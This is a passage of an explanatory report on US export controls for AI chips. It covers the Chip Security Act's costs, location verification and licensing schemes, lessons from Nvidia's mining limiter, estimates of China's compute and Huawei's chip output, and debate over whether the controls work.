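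The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would require ten more BIS employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It puts the cost to private companies below $214 million a year, excluding anything they must do to obtain an export license. Since November, exporters have needed licenses for five more countries, so the estimate now omits more of the actual cost.

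### Security holes, costs and lost trust

Some critics think tracking would make chips easier to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could use the new features to compromise the systems that depend on these chips, including those of American allies. Any software that must answer outside messages gives attackers a target, but a location check only requires the chip to sign a number. It doesn't require a way to switch the chip off or read its data. Operators who keep their systems offline for security could have inspections instead, if the Commerce Department allowed it.

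Industry groups also object to the cost and the deadline. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and others asked Congress for a feasibility review before it imposed "burdensome" requirements. Redesigning a chip usually takes two to three years. Supporters answer that existing chips need only a software update, which might take as little as six months. Both estimates may be right, because the first is for new hardware and the second is for software on chips that already have the key.

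The objection about trust is harder to answer. If foreign buyers think Washington can monitor American chips, they may prefer Huawei's. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about alleged security risks in the H20, which Transformer attributes partly to the tracking bill. Nvidia replied that its chips have no "kill switches" or backdoors and that adding either would be a bad idea.

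The Chinese inquiry is weak evidence against tracking. No law required tracking at the time, and Beijing had its own reasons to steer companies toward domestic chips. Buyers in other countries matter more, and tracking might even help them. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a June 2026 letter in which companies backing the act disputed that it would hurt American sales. Supporters argue that the United States could sell to Malaysia or Indonesia with less fear that the chips would move on to China. Sales to both countries now require licenses, so tracking would help buyers there only if BIS more readily approved those who can prove where their chips are.

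In 2025, when the administration was relaxing controls, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment raised a different doubt, telling Transformer that location verification makes sense only if the US government still wants to restrict China's access to chips. The November rule and the defense bill suggest that it does, although the government also licenses H200s for China.

### Registries and licenses that expire

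To spot a diversion, BIS also needs to know where a chip is supposed to be. A chip registry would record the owner and declared location of every AI chip from the factory onward, much as governments register cars. The committee's version of the act allows the Commerce Department to keep such records but doesn't require it to. Rehman thinks the act should require this, partly because the records could later help verify an international treaty.

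A registry could have flagged Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs before Nvidia cataloged the company's equipment. Adding regular location checks would expose such a gap as soon as the chips stopped responding.

The burden of a chip registry would depend on which chips the government includes. Owners would have to report every sale, repair and disposal. That would be easy for a cloud company with 50,000 GPUs but a nuisance for a repair shop that combines parts from several dead cards. Leaving out gaming cards would spare most hobbyists and small traders, but the registry would then miss some of the hardware that decentralized training can use.

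Foster plans to go further in 2027 by introducing a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to verify the license before it could connect. Researchers have proposed a similar scheme in which each chip has a usage allowance that runs down as it calculates, and the owner needs a new one when it runs out. Unlike tracking, this would eventually stop a smuggled chip from working for the smuggler's customer.

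One design that Ansari describes spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but Nvidia designed these for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them.

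None of this is ready to use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If companies took the full time, most AI chips would not have it until well into the 2030s.

Ansari argues that the hardware needn't be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves visible traces, as it does on the seals nuclear inspectors use. That is a sensible standard for a treaty that lets inspectors into data centers. Export controls need hardware that can withstand tampering, because BIS can't send an inspector to check the seal on a smuggled chip in Shenzhen.

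### The lesson of the mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict how buyers use its chips. In February 2021, during a shortage of gaming cards, it launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected when the card was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut its mining speed by about half, without affecting games. Nvidia said a "secure handshake" between the chip and its software protected the limiter. A few months later, it added limiters to other models.

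The limiter first failed within weeks of the launch, when Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that disabled it on the RTX 3060. The company withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. Outside developers then won back part of the lost speed on other cards. In May 2022, about 15 months after the launch, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of them. Earlier that year, hackers who had broken into Nvidia's network demanded that the company remove the limiter and leaked certificates it used to sign its software.

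Location checks should be harder to defeat than the limiter was. The limiter inferred what a card was calculating from its behavior, while a location check verifies that a chip holds a particular key, which is a much better understood problem. One download could unlock every limited card of a given model, but if each chip has its own key, stealing one exposes only that chip. A flaw in software that all the chips share could be much worse. Owners who removed the limiter also benefited immediately and attracted no attention, whereas owners whose chips stop responding to location checks do attract attention.

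Expiring licenses are closer to the mining limiter, because they take away performance that the owner has paid for. The owner of a smuggled chip would have a strong incentive to break the lock and would only have to succeed once. The reward would also be much greater than for breaking the mining limiter, since an H100 costs roughly 80 times as much as an RTX 3060 did at launch. Chinese workshops already rebuild gaming cards and alter the cards' software, and a state laboratory would have far better equipment.

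Manufacturers can protect secret keys quite well, even from the people holding the device, as they do in bank cards and phones. Nvidia designed the limiter to keep gaming cards available for gamers, and didn't need to protect it that well. But better hardware wouldn't have prevented the accidental driver release. If chips relied on expiring licenses, a similar mistake could unlock smuggled ones for good, because their owners would have no reason to install the corrected software.

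## Have the chip controls worked so far?

The controls have left China with much less AI compute than the United States and much smaller data centers, but Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months. The Chinese military can probably still get enough chips, because many military uses need only a few. Supporters and critics can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the policy works, because supporters tend to cite the gap in compute and critics the small gap in models.

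### China's total compute

In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
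| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |

The chips inside China total 1.8 million H100-equivalents, about 9% of the 20 million that the leading designers had sold worldwide. This is close to Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of about 10%. Counting rented chips raises the share to 14%. Some published figures are lower because they omit a whole category of chips. For example, Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its count of who owns the world's AI chips.

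A second ChinaTalk article started from the compute needed to train and serve China's models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two authors worked independently, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The known workload would need only about 558,000 H100-equivalents. The author then assumed that 20% of the whole stock is in use at any time:

558,000 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million.

If 40% were in use, the answer would be 1.4 million.

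A reader of ChinaTalk's first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second at the end of 2025. That is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s if the figure counts operations on 16-bit numbers, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, but only 800,000 if it counts operations on 8-bit numbers.

### What China gained in 2026

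Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, forecast that China would acquire computing power in 2026 equal to about 320,000 Nvidia B300s, or roughly 800,000 H100s if each B300 counts as 2.5 H100s. The table splits the forecast by source and compares it with what is known as of December.

| Source | Forecast (H100-equivalents) | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 480,000 | About 80,000 to 110,000 sold in one quarter |
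| Huawei chips made in China | 200,000 | About 880,000 from Huawei in total |
| Smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad | 120,000 | No estimate yet |

The H200 sales started late and soon stopped. By August, Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China but still forecast no data-center revenue there, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned in November, announced the end of the shipments without giving a reason.

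The $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 109,000 H200s at $22,000 to $30,000 each. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several of them reportedly received about 10,000 chips each, which fits that range. Reuters also reported that about 600,000 more H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large imports. That is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's figures. That many chips would cost $13 billion to $18 billion, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as Chinese sales that quarter. They may have belonged to Nvidia or a distributor, or the number may be too high. If they exist and Beijing lets them in, the number of legal H200s will exceed the forecast after all.

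The forecast of Huawei's chip production was much too low. It predicted that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor in most AI chips, would limit production. Huawei got around part of the shortage by putting a cheaper, slower kind of memory in half of its 2026 chips and using up old stocks of foreign HBM on many of the others. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips this year.

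Huawei's production and the known H200 sales add up to almost a million H100-equivalents, a little more than the forecast total even without counting smuggled chips. The forecast was therefore roughly right about how much compute China would gain but wrong about where it would come from.

China is gaining compute quickly, but the rest of the world is gaining it faster. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the leading chip designers had sold in all previous years combined. Even if smugglers brought in as many chips in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025, the chips inside China would total about 3.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. That would be less than 8% of the world's stock, even with the 2026 chips from Google, Amazon and AMD left out of the world total.

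### The largest data centers

A country's total compute is a poor guide to the largest training run it can carry out, because its chips may be spread across many data centers. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's size at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. Epoch AI uses satellite images to see when a building is finished and when its cooling tower fans are turning. It estimates power from the cooling equipment, and the number of chips from company statements and the kinds of chip available. One building, with 19,000 H100-equivalents, was running in June 2025, and two more were running by August 2026. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

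Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia that is larger than Horinger and that ByteDance may own and use. It has 123,000 H100-equivalents, only about 11% of Colossus 2's capacity, though it could triple in size by the third quarter of 2027. There may be others that outsiders haven't found. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because the data include only verified systems.

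Projects already operating account for only 7.46% of Inner Mongolia's planned investment in computing, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026). The firm doesn't think the plan relies on Nvidia chips. If that's right, the region is betting that Chinese factories can supply the chips for the remaining projects.

These sites are small by American standards but, in theory, large enough for a frontier training run. At 30% of peak speed, Horinger could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days and match Grok 4's estimated training compute in four months. Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 FLOP in under two days, which leaves its owner far more time for experiments and serving customers.

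It is less certain whether a large cluster of Huawei chips can complete such a run. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has since trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* says the technical plausibility of Meituan's claim needs checking.

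It is also unclear whether DeepSeek will train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Some reports say it will, but TechNode (2026) reports that the company wants at least 160,000 of the new Ascend 950DT chips for running models and has no current plans to train on them. The chips would go into a roughly one-gigawatt data center in Inner Mongolia that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

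### Models four months behind

Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, but by Epoch AI's measure the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed models by only about four months. Critics can reasonably call that a poor result for controls that are more than four years old. But the small gap doesn't show that China can do without American chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) covers 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and reports that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained only on Chinese chips came out in January 2024. More recently, traces of Blackwell chips have turned up in models from four Chinese companies. Chinese developers have had American chips throughout, through legal sales, smuggling and overseas rental, and good engineering has helped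 them get more out of those chips.

The small gap is therefore evidence that developers are getting around the controls, and that a developer can stay close behind the leaders with less compute than they use. It is weak evidence about what would happen if developers could no longer get around the controls.

Compute also limits how many people can use a model. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. A shortage of chips for serving customers may be one reason. Lower prices probably contribute too, as do open-weight models, which anyone can run without paying the developer. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of the controls' effect, though it does show that Chinese companies have much less money to spend on chips.

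### Why the military may need few chips

BIS justified the controls in 2023 by the need to slow China's military modernization, but they are least likely to work for that purpose, because many military uses of AI involve running or adapting an existing model. Suppose a program that looks for vehicles in satellite images needs a trillion operations per image. One server with eight H100s, running at 30% of peak speed, could check about 4,700 images a second, or 400 million a day.

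Chinese procurement records show purchases of restricted chips that could be enough to adapt an open-weight model for military use. C4ADS traced 56 restricted chips to universities and institutes, many with defense ties. If they were H100s, together they could train such a model with 70 billion parameters on military documents and terminology in about eight weeks, based on the chip-hours SEA-LION's developers needed to adapt Llama. The contracts don't show what the buyers did with the chips, and the most sensitive purchases probably don't appear in public records.

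The military can also use other people's data centers. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the Washington think tank SCSP, examined 856 organizations involved in building China's AI data centers. At least 88 had documented ties to the People's Liberation Army, the defense industry or organizations under US sanctions. According to the report, new data centers are serving military applications, and Chinese developers are offering AI for drones and command systems. The 88 probably aren't all military suppliers, though, because an organization can have ties to a sanctioned one without working for the army.

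A chip shortage would affect China's military more if it wanted to train its own frontier model or run thousands of AI agents at once. Even then, commercial companies would probably run short first. The Chinese government can keep H200s away from Alibaba and ByteDance, so it can presumably reserve enough compute for its armed forces. Limiting China's total chip supply therefore restricts its military indirectly, while trying to do so by searching for a few dozen smuggled chips is nearly hopeless.

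### Nvidia's lost market

Opponents argue that the controls help Huawei at Nvidia's expense. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He has also called DeepSeek's shift to Huawei a "horrible outcome" for America. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has defended selling China less powerful Nvidia chips so that Huawei doesn't get the whole market.

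Their argument depends largely on software. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA platform, which makes it hard to switch to another company's chips. If Chinese developers can't get Nvidia chips, they have to write for Huawei's platform, CANN. They find its faults, Huawei fixes them, and the next customer has less reason to prefer Nvidia. Huawei can also spend the revenue on better chips and eventually sell them abroad. Epoch AI considers this cycle plausible but says it has barely begun, since CANN is still years behind CUDA.

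Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese business. Blablová and Rahman put its share of China's AI chip market at 90% before the controls, and Huang said in May 2025 that it had fallen to 50%. In the quarter after the H20 restriction, Nvidia sold no H20s in China, and its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The licensed sales of $2.4 billion in autumn 2026 were about 2% of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. Its forecast for the next quarter includes no such sales.

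Yet the loss has hurt Nvidia little so far. In the same results, its quarterly data-center revenue was $107.6 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. As long as the company can sell everything it makes, a chip that it can't sell in China goes to another customer. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centers will cost it more. The investment bank Jefferies expects a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue next year, or 10% to 14% of the latest quarter's revenue at an annual rate. Kress expects demand from other buyers to make up for the loss.

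The loss of Chinese orders would matter more to Nvidia if AI spending fell, because the company would then need them. Beijing caused part of the loss by refusing most H200s.

### Have the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking?

Huawei's output has grown quickly under the controls. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is almost twice the 2025 figure. A Huawei executive quoted by Geopolitechs said in 2025 that domestic chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, says in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. It thinks AI development could shift from an ecosystem centered on America to one centered on China.

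The controls have probably contributed to this growth, because customers who would otherwise have chosen Nvidia bought from Huawei. But Huawei released its first Ascend chip for training in 2019, three years before the controls on AI chips, and much of its recent output relied on foreign components. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip in 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through a shell company, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM just before the United States restricted it in December 2024.

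That stockpile will probably run out this year. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, the total computing power of the chips it makes would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. More customers can't increase the supply quickly, because a memory maker needs years to add production lines and learn to run them well.

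Huawei also has trouble with the processors themselves. Without the most advanced lithography machines, its manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as TSMC. Huawei can compensate with larger pieces of silicon, but one defect can ruin a piece, so larger ones fail more often. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone processor of 137 square millimeters, 70% of which come out working. With the same density of defects, the share of working processors at 800 square millimeters would be

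0.7^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%.

By the same formula, shrinking a piece from 665 to 400 square millimeters raises the share from 18% to 35%. Huawei made roughly this change between the Ascend 910C and the 950. The smaller size helps explain why the new 950DT does only half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

To calculate Nvidia's lead over what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI multiplies the ratio of the two companies' usable memory by the ratio of the computing power they pair with each gigabyte.

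| Year | Nvidia's advantage in memory supply | Advantage in compute per gigabyte | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

China's memory shortage should therefore ease considerably by 2028, but Nvidia's faster chips would cancel out most of the gain. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home in 2028, it would produce only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei does better on memory speed, which matters more for running models, but even by that measure its domestic output would be only about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028.

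Epoch AI also considered a very optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, no more than 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. This would be a small share of the market but several times all the compute China has now. The small share might therefore do little to reassure a government that worries about what China can do rather than whether it leads.

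Memory and manufacturing limit China partly because of controls on goods other than AI chips, although people sometimes present them as limits that would exist with or without controls. The United States also restricts sales of HBM, and it has worked with the Netherlands to restrict lithography machines. The argument that controls help Huawei by removing a competitor applies mainly to controls on finished AI chips, since those on memory and machinery hurt Huawei directly.

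### What China would have without controls

Nobody can observe how much compute China would have had without the controls, but spending on the H20 can be used to estimate part of their effect roughly. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, and got about 224,000 H100-equivalents. At the 2025 price, the same money would have bought 600,000 to 820,000 H100s, so the speed limit left Chinese buyers with about 380,000 to 600,000 fewer H100-equivalents on these purchases alone. The additional chips would have increased the compute inside China by 20% to 33%. The loss was mostly in training, because the H20 runs many models as well as an H100 does.

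Chinese companies would also have bought more chips overall, and wouldn't have paid smugglers' markups. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That many H200s would have cost at least $66 billion, so 3 million is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Some of the chips would only have replaced computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is equivalent to about a million H100s.

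Without export controls, Huawei would be a stronger rival to Nvidia. TSMC made Huawei's chips until the United States cut Huawei off. Otherwise, Huawei could have moved to TSMC's newer processes and bought all the Korean memory it could afford. China might then have more Nvidia chips and also better Huawei chips, which weakens the claim that Washington created its own competitor.

Both governments have also changed policy too often for a clear test of the controls. Washington restricted the H20, relented within three months, and in 2026 licensed the H200, which is more than six times as fast. The H200 sales could have tested whether American chips slow Huawei down, but Beijing let in too few to tell. And until the November 2026 rule, the controls mainly restricted where Chinese companies could put the best chips, but left them free to use those chips elsewhere.

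The controls also take time to have an effect. The 2024 restrictions on memory barely reduced Huawei's output in 2025, because it was using its stockpile. In 2027, Huawei will have to rely much more on Chinese memory, and large overseas clusters will need licenses. If the rules stay in place that long, the gap between Chinese and American models at the end of 2027 will be much better evidence of whether the controls work than the present gap of four months.
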